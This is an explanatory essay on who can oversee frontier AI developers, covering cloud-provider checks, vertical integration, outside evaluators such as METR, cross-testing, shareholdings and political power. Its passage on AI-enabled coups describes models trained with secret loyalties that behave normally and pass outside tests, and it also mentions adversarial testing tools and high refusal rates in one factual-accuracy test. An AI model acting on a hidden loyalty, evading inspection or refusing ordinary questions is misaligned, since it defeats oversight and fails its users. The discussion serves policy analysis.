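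Heim and colleagues propose four jobs for the cloud company. It would guard the model against theft, keep records of how much compute each customer uses, verify who its customers are and roughly what they are doing, and restrict service for customers that break the rules. Airlines already do much the same when they keep passenger lists, check identities and refuse boarding, and banks do so to prevent money laundering. Far fewer companies can supply frontier-scale compute than can run a bank, so compute providers are easier to regulate.

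Cloud companies already collect much of the information for billing. Heim and colleagues think this would probably be enough to tell training from inference and to measure how much compute a job used. Cloud companies would need the customer's code and data to find out what data a model was learning from or whether the developer had run a particular safety test. They could therefore detect an undeclared training run much more easily than a careless one. A customer might also disguise its work or move it to a country with looser rules.

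The United States began to write such rules under President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110. The Department of Commerce proposed requiring cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report when one trained a highly capable model. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend these requirements to American customers working at the frontier. A separate proposal would have made developers of the most capable models, and owners of the largest computing clusters, report to the government directly. It was still open for comment in October 2024, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, sent the department suggestions on testing and security.

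President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The customer rule also rested on an order Trump signed in 2021, so the revocation didn't end it, but neither proposal appears to have become a final rule. American cloud companies therefore seem to have no general federal duty to report large training runs.

A rule about customers does not apply to an integrated company that uses its own data centres, while a rule about clusters would have covered Google and Meta as well as the companies that rent.

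### When the developer owns the data centre

Heim and colleagues saw this gap and wrote that a developer shouldn't be able to escape the rules by calling its computing internal or by failing to list itself as a customer. But under a rule that treats the developer as its own cloud company, the developer would still be overseeing itself.

| Job | Separate cloud company | Developer with its own data centres |
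|---|---|---|
| Guarding the model | Protects several developers' models and spreads the cost | Protects its own model and has every reason to |
| Keeping records | Has its own billing and usage data | Has the only set of records |
| Verifying | Can compare a developer's claims with what the machines did | Can only vouch for itself |
| Refusing service | Can limit or cut off compute | Would have to stop itself |

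Integration weakens security least, since no company wants a competitor or a foreign government to steal its model. Integration also removes an outside supplier's ability to refuse the developer service. A regulator could still compare the developer's records with its electricity bills or chip deliveries, but these show the size of a data centre better than the work done in it.

By this measure, OpenAI and Anthropic have more outside observers than Google, Meta or SpaceX, which run their own data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic's newer leases, such as those under Anthropic Direct, may narrow this gap, because a landlord probably learns much less about a tenant's computing than a cloud company does. Anthropic can lose an outside observer by moving its computing from a cloud company to a leased data centre, without owning the data centre itself.

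A second source of compute also weakens suppliers as a checkpoint. Anthropic's software for moving work between different chips protects the company from a supplier that demands more money, and also from one that objects to a model. In hold-up theory, a supplier's leverage is a problem for the developer, but oversight depends on that leverage. Large training runs are a partial exception because, as Heim and colleagues note, they need chips in one place, so a single supplier would still see most of such a run.

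### Why suppliers rarely refuse

No cloud company appears to have cut off a frontier developer over safety. The refusals described so far came from developers, who acted for commercial reasons or because their terms had been broken. Anthropic withdrew most of Windsurf's capacity in less than a week, so a supplier can act quickly when its own interests are at stake.

A cloud company has a lot to lose by refusing to supply a developer. Amazon depends on Anthropic for a large part of its future cloud orders, and some suppliers also hold shares in the developers they serve. Suppose a supplier earns $2 billion a year in profit from a developer, and believes the developer's next training run has a 1 per cent chance of causing an accident that would cost the supplier $50 billion. The supplier's expected loss is $500 million, less than its profit, so it carries on. It doesn't pay for the expected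 harm to everyone else, which is $10 billion if the same accident would cost them $1 trillion.

A legal duty would change the supplier's decision. If it were sure to be fined $3 billion for serving a developer that had broken the rules, refusing would be cheaper. Heim and colleagues argue for legal obligations of this kind, along with ethical ones. Without such obligations, a cloud company has little reason to look at its records, even though they could be useful to a regulator.

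So a developer that builds its own data centre today removes a check that has hardly worked. It may matter more that the check becomes harder to make work later, because a government can require an existing independent supplier to report but can't easily create a new one.

### OpenAI buys a testing company

Customers can check a model too, by attacking it before they rely on it. Promptfoo makes software that sends an application large numbers of hostile inputs and records which ones succeed, for example in making it reveal private data, misuse a tool or ignore its instructions. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it was buying Promptfoo and would build the technology into Frontier, its platform for business agents.

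Promptfoo had only 23 employees, but its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used it, 130,000 were active each month, and teams at over a quarter of Fortune 500 companies relied on it. They promised to keep the software open source, continue serving existing customers and support many companies' models. Promptfoo now describes itself as part of OpenAI and still open source.

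Nobody appears to have published evidence on whether OpenAI's competitors used Promptfoo or have stopped using it. Its known users are mostly businesses that build on AI models, and they would be harmed most if its tests became less neutral. OpenAI now decides which attacks Promptfoo adds first and how it scores the results, and a customer may use those scores to choose between GPT and Claude.

The open-source licence gives the same protection here as it does for uv. Anyone can read the tests, so a crude bias towards OpenAI's models would be visible, and users could fork the code. But a fork of a security tool quickly becomes less useful unless somebody keeps adding new attacks. The licence also doesn't cover what OpenAI builds inside Frontier. OpenAI plans to offer customers reports there for their own oversight and compliance work, so they would be checking OpenAI's agents with records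 from OpenAI's software.

Frontier's customers may still be safer than before, because many companies would never have tested their agents if testing weren't built in. But customers who want a second opinion will have to get it from a company that doesn't sell the model.

### What an outside evaluator depends on

Promptfoo tests a model from the outside. To judge whether a developer's whole safety programme is adequate, an evaluator needs to see training records, internal incidents and unreleased models, which only the developer can provide. The evaluator also needs money and permission to publish. METR's work on Anthropic shows how much each of these matters.

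Anthropic regularly publishes a report on the catastrophic risks its models might pose. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the part of the February report about the danger that models might automate AI research. The original review concluded that Anthropic's argument didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR published it with a version updated for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report, so the public could compare the two.

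The next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August with passages removed. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed the report's claim that there was little risk of catastrophe from models pursuing aims their developer didn't intend. The reviewers read the internal version, had no other evidence, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to its safeguards and training, and described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

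Some of the examples Anthropic left out of the public report made Jurkovic and colleagues think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Five days earlier, Anthropic had announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. METR used this wider access for two reports in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold Anthropic had set for AI that can automate AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research.

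| METR's report | What METR saw | Anthropic's rights | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, October | The internal risk report only | To veto the review or redact any of it | Nothing |
| Automated research, November | A private risk report and much other non-public data | To redact non-public information | Some material, which METR describes in general terms |
| Speed of research, November | The same wider access | To redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

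The new terms let METR say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, which was an important improvement. METR could also publish its main conclusions freely. But although METR learned more, the public could check less. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", a reasonable aim that anybody worried about a race between developers might share.

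Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this kind of trust is premature. An accountant can vouch for a company's books because accountants agree on how to read them. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so outsiders need the evidence as well as a verdict. METR's account supports this argument. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other researchers can't tell whether they would have read it as METR did.

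Money and personal ties raise a different problem. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Of its own evaluators, METR is a nonprofit that raises donations, and Accenture is a large consulting firm with many commercial clients. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't. It notes that METR discloses strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and that METR works in a research centre that also houses some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to step aside. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports wider doubts about the independence of AI evaluation and the state of its science.

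Gyges's other objection is harder to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisors. METR has published conclusions that Anthropic must have disliked, which is some evidence of independence, but it can only report problems for others to act on. Several bills in Congress would strengthen evaluators' position. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees, can request an external review of the risk report, but according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it had not done so.

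Integration makes an evaluator more dependent on the developer's word. An evaluator who wanted to know how much compute Anthropic had used for a model could, with Anthropic's permission, ask Amazon or Google, much as an auditor confirms a company's bank balance with its bank. Google supplies the compute for its own models, so an evaluator of one of those would have no separate supplier to ask.

### Competitors as testers

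A rival developer has the skill to test a frontier model and no interest in protecting its maker's reputation. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran some of their own safety tests on each other's models, and both published the results in August. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's reasoning models behaved about as well as its own or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with dangerous requests. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more and made more mistakes. The models were already on sale, so the exchange couldn't have delayed their release.

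By the time the results came out, Anthropic had already cut off OpenAI's ordinary commercial access to Claude, though it said OpenAI could still use the model for safety testing. When a developer refuses to sell to competitors for business reasons, a competitor that wants to test its model needs permission and can do only what the developer allows.

OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly came close to a more formal arrangement in 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) cites a report on the podcast The AI Daily Brief that the two companies had got as far as drawing up contracts for mutual testing, then dropped the plan for unknown reasons. This is second-hand, and neither company's account is public. Elon Musk later proposed something similar, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months".

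Ehsan suggests why lawyers might have advised against testing by a rival. The tester would learn where the model breaks and could train its own model on the answers (distillation), a worry OpenAI has stated about SpaceX. A rival's written warning would also be damaging evidence in court if the developer released the model anyway and somebody was hurt. A company can avoid that risk by refusing to be tested, so voluntary schemes tend to collapse. A rule that applied to every developer would remove the disadvantage of agreeing.

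That fear of liability is the best argument for cross-testing, because a warning that a company can safely ignore does little good. But rivals aren't neutral, and each might exaggerate the other's faults. Ehsan also warns that two dominant companies might approve each other's models and make life harder for smaller competitors without improving safety.

### One responsible company or several cautious ones

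There is a respectable case that a single company in charge of everything is easier to hold responsible than a long chain of companies, even though the argument so far assumes that more parties mean more safety. If an AI agent causes an accident, an integrated developer has nobody else to blame, while a developer in a chain can blame the application maker, who can blame the cloud company or the firm that tested the software.

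An integrated developer may also take more care. Suppose an accident would cost 100, any one of five companies could prevent it by spending 30, and a court would split the damages equally among them. Each would pay 20 in damages, so none would spend the 30 unless they agreed to share the cost. A single company doing all five jobs would spend 30 to avoid losing 100.

*Horizontal and Vertical Integration*, by the research group AI Impacts, argues for dividing the AI supply chain among separate companies. It imagines an industry in which one company makes the GPUs, another makes the operating systems, a third collects training data, a fourth trains base models and a fifth adapts them. Any of the five could slow the others down if it decided that AI was becoming dangerous, because the others would have no competitor to turn to, though nobody could stop development completely. If one company did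 all five jobs, the race between developers would end, but everything would depend on how cautious that company was.

How much the chain could help can be illustrated with invented numbers. If each of the five companies has a 30 per cent chance of being cautious enough to object to a dangerous project, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one objects is 83 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for a single company. But companies that all earn their money from the same boom won't decide independently, and if they always agreed, five would be no better than one. A chain also obstructs good projects. If each company independently had a 10 per cent chance of objecting to a safe project, at least one would object 41 per cent of the time.

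The imagined supply chain has no competition at any stage. AI Impacts considers this good for a technology that could threaten human survival, although antitrust law usually treats mergers between competitors as more dangerous than vertical ones. In reality, a cloud company that refused to serve a developer would probably lose the work to another cloud company. ASML and TSMC are closer to the imagined case, since developers have few or no alternatives to them. A developer that owns its data centres and applications still depends on both companies, but they are too far removed from model training to see much of it.

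The argument for a single responsible company also has two weaknesses. A law could make the developer liable for the whole accident no matter who owned the data centre, which would give the developer the same reason to spend the 30. Liability also deters a company only if it can pay the damages. A company worth 25 can't lose more than 25, so it wouldn't spend 30 to prevent an accident that cost 100.

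To find out what happened, a court would want usage records from someone other than the defendant, an evaluator's report that omits nothing important, or a competitor's written warning. Integration may leave only one company to blame, but that company may also hold all the evidence.

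## How many independent actors can still check a dominant developer?

A company is hard to hold to account when it has all the evidence about its own conduct, so it matters how many outsiders can find out what a developer is doing and make it change course. An outsider is an independent check if it can see what the developer does, can put pressure on it, and does not depend on its success. It needs information to know when to act and power to do more than complain. A company that profits when the developer does well may have both and still keep quiet.

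### More developers

Frontier developers have more competitors than they used to. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026, while the number of active models rose from 22 to 453. In three years, the number of developers on what it calls the AI economic frontier, the best performance that customers can buy at each price, has risen from 2 to 8. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026.

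Customers have clearly gained from this, but the OECD still considers the market highly oligopolistic, and a developer can be on the frontier without being a close rival of the one with the strongest model. Suppose one developer sells a model that scores 90 on a test for $10, and another sells a model that scores 60 for $1. Both are on the frontier, because nobody offers a higher score at either price. But a customer whose work needs a score of 80 can buy only from the first developer, which therefore faces little competition from the second.

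Many developers also share suppliers. Three companies had 74 per cent of the world's cloud market in 2023, and Nvidia dominated the market for data-centre chips. If one of those suppliers raised its prices or favoured its own models, many of the 47 developers would suffer at once.

Competition also pressures developers only over what customers notice. Customers soon find out if a model is slow or expensive, but they can't tell whether the developer skipped a safety test or what an unreleased model is doing inside the company. If skipping the test allows an earlier release, the developer may even gain an advantage over its competitors. Having more sellers still helps once a problem becomes public, because customers can then switch.

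### Who owns shares in whom

Some of the companies that might restrain OpenAI and Anthropic also own part of them. Anthropic's two largest corporate shareholders, Amazon and Google, held 14.6 and 13.4 per cent of the company when trading began on 19 November, according to its final prospectus, as reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. Amazon also holds notes, a kind of loan, that it can exchange for shares. Exchanging all of them would raise its stake to 23.6 per cent, but their terms set a limit of 12 per cent. Amazon could have waived that limit but did not.

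Google's figure includes shares it bought alongside the public sale. Anthropic sold about $26.0 billion of stock privately to seven of its suppliers: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC (Anthropic, 2026). Google and Nvidia each committed $10 billion, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), which leaves about $6 billion for the other five.

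Outsiders know less about OpenAI. It sent regulators a draft prospectus in June, but confidentially, according to Wehner's *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (2026). Most of the evidence therefore comes from its shareholders. *What Microsoft's 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (om.co, 2026) puts Microsoft's stake at about 27 per cent, citing its quarterly filing for March. CentrumXP's Polish-language article *Microsoft po raz pierwszy wyjawił, ile zarobił na współpracy z OpenAI* gives the same figure from the annual report for the year to June. SoftBank has invested $64.6 billion for roughly 13 per cent, according to Singh's *OpenAI Is SoftBank's Investment, Customer and Collateral* (2026).

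Only estimates are available for Amazon's and Nvidia's stakes in OpenAI. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, divided the sums they had promised by OpenAI's expected valuation of $850 billion. Amazon's first $15 billion would buy about 1.8 per cent, and the full $50 billion would buy 5.9 per cent. Siegler also thought that new investors had diluted Microsoft's stake to about 23 per cent, but Microsoft still reported 27 per cent in later filings.

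| Shareholder | Stake in OpenAI | Stake in Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 27% (filing, June 2026) | About 1.3% (estimate, March 2026), plus shares bought in November |
| Amazon | 1.8% to 5.9% (estimate, March 2026) | 14.6% (prospectus, November 2026) |
| Google | None reported | 13.4% (prospectus, November 2026) |
| Nvidia | About 4% (estimate, March 2026) | About 2.6% (estimate, March 2026), plus shares bought in November |
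| SoftBank | About 13% (company results, November 2026) | None reported |

Anthropic has sold many more shares since March, so the estimates for Microsoft and Nvidia are out of date.

Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic are Class N shares, which carry no votes. Anthropic says the holders of this class are "primarily strategic business partners". The shares generally gain a vote only when their holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. A company that the seven co-founders set up holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters.

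This arrangement protects Anthropic from a cloud company that wants to run it for its own benefit. It also leaves Amazon with a strong financial reason to want Anthropic to prosper and no vote to restrain it. Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $161 billion at the listing price. If Amazon refused to serve Anthropic over a safety concern, and the news cut Anthropic's value by a fifth, Amazon would lose about $32 billion on its stake, plus the lost cloud sales.

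Amazon's stake in Anthropic also has a benefit, which is that it makes foreclosure less tempting. Suppose Amazon could earn an extra $100 million from its own Nova models by giving Anthropic worse service, at a cost to Anthropic of $500 million in profit. Amazon would lose about $73 million through its shares, so it would gain only about $27 million. Sharing in Anthropic's losses also makes Amazon less likely to refuse to serve it over safety concerns.

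Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Lichtenberg reports that Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such deals as FTC chair, said the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about.

### The effect of a silent stake on prices

Economists call a stake silent when it gives its owner a share of a company's profits but no influence over its decisions. *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (O'Brien and Salop, 2000) showed how such a stake can weaken competition. A company that raises its price loses some customers to rivals, along with the profit it made on them. If it owns 15 per cent of a rival, it gets back 15 cents of every dollar of profit the rival makes from those customers, so it loses less by raising the price.

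O'Brien and Salop measured this by adjusting the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the usual measure of concentration, which adds up the squares of the companies' market shares. If three developers had 40, 30 and 30 per cent of a market, the index would be 40² + 30² + 30², or 3,400. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same index, in this case about 2.94.

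Now suppose that one of the developers with 30 per cent buys a silent stake of 15 per cent in each of the other two. Each stake adds its size multiplied by the market shares of the two companies it connects:

- 0.15 × 30 × 40 = 180
- 0.15 × 30 × 30 = 135

The index rises by 315 to 3,715, equivalent to 2.69 equal-sized companies. Customers still see three developers, but their prices will tend to rise as if a quarter of a company had left the market. Under their 2023 merger guidelines, American authorities presume harm when a merger raises the ordinary index by more than 100 points to above 1,800. A silent stake still does much less damage than a merger. If the two developers with 30 per cent merged completely, the index would rise by 1,800, compared with 135 from a silent stake.

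The index is based on a model in which companies sell the same product and compete by choosing how much to sell. In this model, the average profit margin equals the index divided by 10,000 and then by the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage fall in sales when prices rise by 1 per cent. With an elasticity of 2, the stakes raise the average margin from 17.0 to 18.6 per cent of the price, if market shares stay the same.

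A stake that came with control would be more dangerous. An owner with 15 per cent of a rival and full control of it could make the rival give up $6 of profit to earn the owner's own business $1, because the owner would bear only 90 cents of the loss. Anthropic's non-voting shares rule out that kind of abuse.

With realistic numbers, the effect on prices is probably small. *Artificial Intelligence* found that every provider had less than a fifth of frontier model use in July 2026, so Google's stake in Anthropic would add less than 54 points to the index (0.134 × 20 × 20). Microsoft owns a larger part of OpenAI but relies heavily on other companies' models, so it has less business of its own to protect. SoftBank's stake adds nothing because SoftBank doesn't compete with OpenAI in models. The index therefore doesn't capture that SoftBank is also OpenAI's landlord and might one day have to decide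 whether to turn OpenAI away.

### Who passes the three tests

The table applies the three tests to each group that might restrain a frontier developer.

| Actor | Can it see what the developer does? | Can it impose a cost? | Is it independent of the developer's success? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival developers | Partly: they can use released models, but need permission to test others | Yes: they can win its customers or refuse to supply it | Mostly: but Google owns part of Anthropic, and SpaceX rents it compute | Partial check |
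| Chip suppliers | Barely: they know what they delivered | Yes, while chips are scarce | No: Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom also own shares in Anthropic | Not independent |
| Cloud suppliers | Partly: they see how much compute it uses, but not its data or safety tests | Yes: they can limit or end service | No: they sell to it, and the largest own shares in it | Not independent |
| Business customers | Partly: they see how the product behaves | Yes, if many leave together | Mostly: but some have built products around one model | Partial check |
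| Evaluators | Yes, as far as the developer lets them | Hardly: they can publish criticism | Partly: they can avoid its money, but not its permission | See but can't act |
| Investors | Partly: they see the accounts and the risks it discloses | Yes: they can sell or refuse new money | No: they lose if it does | Not independent |
| Boards | Yes: directors can ask for anything | Yes: they can dismiss the chief executive | Depends on who appoints them and what they own | Strong on paper |
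| Governments | Partly: they see what the law lets them demand | Yes: they can fine it, sue it or order it to stop | Mostly | Closest to a full check |

None of them clearly passes all three tests. Cloud suppliers come close on information and power, but they increasingly depend on the developers they supply. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion, or about 11 per cent of its revenue, in the quarter to September 2026. CentrumXP puts OpenAI's contribution for the whole previous financial year at $24.1 billion. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) cites an analysis that attributes about 70 per cent of Microsoft's AI revenue to OpenAI. Microsoft could survive without that money, but its AI business would be much smaller.

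SoftBank would find it even harder to refuse. Its subsidiary SB Energy will run OpenAI's campus in Ohio. SoftBank has also raised a $10 billion loan with safeguards tied to its OpenAI shares, which it valued at $99.6 billion (Singh). If SB Energy shut OpenAI out of the campus, SoftBank would lose rent and reduce the value of the shares that support its own borrowing.

Business customers are more independent, and most of Anthropic's can cut their usage with little notice. But each accounts for a small part of the developer's revenue, so they have to leave in large numbers to matter, and they often reach the model through a company that has a stake in the developer. Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud marketplaces accounted for about 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. A marketplace that offers several developers' models makes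 it easier for customers to leave any one developer. It also lets the cloud company collect a fee on each sale and see Anthropic's prices, while the customer learns nothing more about how Anthropic trains its models.

Investors can punish a developer, but they care about its value. In October, METR published a critical review of Anthropic's risk report. A month later, Anthropic and some of its existing shareholders sold $93.5 billion of shares to the public. The review didn't prevent the sale, though we can't tell what the shares would have sold for without it. An investor who thought an accident was unlikely, or that most of the damage would fall on other people, had little reason to mind the criticism.

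A board can be a much stronger check because it doesn't need permission to look inside the company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is unusual because its trustees choose a majority of the company's directors but are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. On paper, a board chosen this way could pass all three tests. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust, and that both groups generally own shares. The Trust therefore keeps its power only as long as the people with the most to gain from Anthropic's growth accept it.

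OpenAI's board had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but could not make the dismissal last. It removed him in November 2023 and reinstated him five days later, after most of the staff had threatened to move to Microsoft. The employees and Microsoft, the largest investor, had a great deal to lose, and the company could not run without them.

Governments have the most power over a dominant developer and depend on it least for money, but they are slow and see only what the law lets them demand. The European Commission's order to Meta over WhatsApp came almost eight months after Meta announced its ban, even though the Commission used an emergency power. A model usually spends only a few months on the OECD's frontier, so a government moving at that speed might rule on a model the developer had already replaced.

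Groups that cannot check a dominant developer alone can still do so together. An evaluator can publish a problem it finds, and customers or a government can then act on it. This works only if the evaluator is allowed to publish enough for others to judge the problem and if customers have another model to switch to.

### Gains and losses at each stage

Vertical integration can add or remove an independent actor. The effect depends largely on whether the developer builds something new or buys an existing company, and on how many companies were already competing at that stage of the supply chain.

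| Stage | Example | What outsiders gain | What they lose | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | OpenAI's Jalapeño | A rival to Nvidia | Some of Nvidia's hold over OpenAI | Gain, if others can buy the chip |
| Data centres | SpaceX's Colossus | Capacity that competitors can rent | A cloud company's separate records | More competition, less oversight |
| Programming tools | Bun and Stainless | Money to maintain free tools | Hosted services that competitors used | Small gain for open tools, loss for hosted ones |
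| Testing | Promptfoo | Tests built into OpenAI's platform | A tester with no model to sell | Loss for customers who want a second opinion |
| Applications the developer builds | Claude Code | Another choice for programmers | Some independent makers' business | Gain, if the independent makers survive |
| Applications the developer buys | Cursor | Perhaps a stronger competitor in coding | An independent customer | Loss of a check, unclear effect on prices |

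The case for integration is strongest in chip design, because one company has had most of the market. Suppose, again with invented shares, that Nvidia has 90 per cent of the market for accelerators and one competitor has the rest. The index is 8,200, or 1.22 equal-sized companies. If a developer's new chip takes 15 percentage points of the market from Nvidia, the index falls to 5,950, or 1.68 companies. The switch removes little oversight, since Nvidia sees almost nothing of what its customers do with its chips and owns shares in several of them.

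The gain is smaller if the developer keeps its chips to itself, because small developers would then have no new seller to buy from. Microsoft's expected purchases of Jalapeño and Anthropic's use of Google's TPUs suggest that some of these chips will reach other companies, though mainly very large ones. TSMC also makes Jalapeño, so the new design does not let anyone avoid the most concentrated part of the supply chain.

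The effect of developers owning data centres is harder to judge. SpaceX built more capacity than it needed, which gave Anthropic a supplier other than the two cloud companies that own 28 per cent of Anthropic. But nobody outside SpaceX has separate records of how it trains its own models.

Buying an application maker reduces the number of independent actors, whereas a new chip increases it. Cursor was both an independent customer and, with its Composer models, a new competitor until SpaceX bought it. The sale would not have changed a concentration index for coding tools, because it did not immediately change Cursor's share of programmers.

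Vertical integration makes it harder for customers to check a developer by acting together. Suppose ten application makers each buy a tenth of a developer's output and all object to something it has done. If all ten are independent, they can take away all its sales, but if the developer owns four of them, the other six can take away only 60 per cent. Each of the six would face the same trouble of switching for a smaller chance of changing the developer's mind, so fewer of them might try.

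## Can an integrated developer turn market power into political power?

When application makers leave a developer, they reduce its market power, meaning its control over prices and who gets access. Political power is the ability to act against the will of other people and, at the extreme, against the law. A company can have a lot of one kind of power and little of the other. Google had an illegal monopoly in search, but it could only appeal Judge Mehta's order about its contracts, not ignore it.

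A company can use money to turn market power into political power in familiar ways, such as lobbying, without owning data centres. The argument about integration is instead about how many people have to cooperate before a powerful organisation can act.

### The need for cooperation

Anyone who wants a large organisation to do something unlawful needs many people to go along with it. Employees have to carry out the orders, suppliers have to deliver and customers have to keep paying. Any of them can refuse or go to the police. Integration reduces the number of outside companies that have to cooperate, and automation reduces the number of employees who have to.

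Suppose a developer's leaders have a secret plan that needs 1,000 employees, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is about 0.004 per cent. If AI did most of the work and only 20 employees had to know, the chance would be 82 per cent. If the plan also needed three outside suppliers, each with a 20 per cent chance of noticing and objecting, the chance that nobody exposed it or objected would be 42 per cent.

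With these invented numbers, integration makes almost no difference while the plan needs 1,000 employees, because one of them will almost certainly talk. Integration matters once AI has replaced most of them, because suppliers then account for much of the remaining risk of exposure. In reality, people don't decide independently. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave together in 2023, and the board gave way.

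When a developer buys a supplier such as a data centre, the engineers who run it can still object, but the developer can now dismiss them.

Anthropic's share prospectus describes a plan that could reduce the need for employees much further. Mowshowitz reads the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. According to the prospectus, as quoted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic's models write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research, including its safety research. If the plan works, Anthropic will depend less on researchers who could resign and on companies that sell it software. It will still need other companies' chips, and probably more of them.

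The prospectus also warns that AI could concentrate power and wealth, and that Anthropic could lose visibility into its own operations as it relies more on Claude. Replacing staff with AI might therefore free leaders from employees who could refuse an order but leave them unable to supervise the systems doing the work.

### From one market to the whole economy

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, argue that market power in AI could become political power because the market could grow so large. They find economies of scale and scope that may concentrate the industry, and they worry about vertical integration and about one developer getting so far ahead that the others can't catch up. If AI could do all the cognitive work that people do, the market for AI models would be the entire economy, and a company that controlled prices and access in that market would have some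 control over every occupation. They think this would probably give the company unprecedented power, well beyond economics, so they see competition policy as a check on power as well as a way to keep prices low.

The argument depends on how capable AI becomes. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that generative AI was a $3 billion market in 2023, about 0.003 per cent of the world economy, so even a monopolist could not have threatened many people. Anthropic alone took in more than five times as much in the first half of 2026, but that is still tiny relative to the world economy. Korinek and Vipra acknowledge that if AI has only minor economic effects, concentration in the industry will hardly matter.

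They also found fierce competition. OpenAI's GPT-4 had a significant lead in September 2023, but by November 2024, 16 developers had models that surpassed the original GPT-4. Users comparing answers from the two best models would have preferred the leader only about 55 per cent of the time. xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. By the OECD's count of developers, competition has grown since, although a breakthrough could still put one developer far ahead.

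### Seizing power with AI

Even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers, and coups have failed when too few of them obeyed. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this restraint by doing the work of the people who might refuse. It describes three developments that would make a coup easier.

| Development | What it requires | What vertical integration adds |
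|---|---|---|
| AI systems that obey one leader replace soldiers and officials | A head of state or other leader who can have such systems installed, and armed forces or agencies that rely on them | Little: a government could buy the systems from several companies |
| AI systems have a secret loyalty to one person or group | Control over training, and inspectors who can't detect the loyalty | Some: a developer with its own applications can spread the model more widely |
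| A few people have exclusive access to the strongest AI | A large lead in capability, a great deal of compute and a way to keep others out | Most: a developer with its own data centres has the only records of what they do |

Secrecy matters most if a developer gives its models hidden loyalties. The developer could train a model to behave normally until the model was in a position to help its makers, and that model might then pass the loyalty on to the models it helped to build. Outside application makers would offer little protection, because they see only the finished model, which would pass their tests. Evaluators with access to the training process would have a better chance of detecting the loyalty.

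Exclusive access to a model can begin for good reasons, as when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. It becomes dangerous when a small group can use a much stronger model than anyone else has for weapons design, planning or hacking, and nobody outside the group knows. A developer that owns its data centres avoids the partial check that a cloud company provides, but a group could also plan a coup on rented compute.

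Davidson and colleagues describe future systems, so their evidence consists of past coups and reasoning about what AI might do. Their argument is strongest on automated armies, because it is easy to see how these would remove the need for willing soldiers, but that route depends on a government rather than on an integrated company.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited, among other uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for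 Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two, saying that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law was not written with AI in mind.

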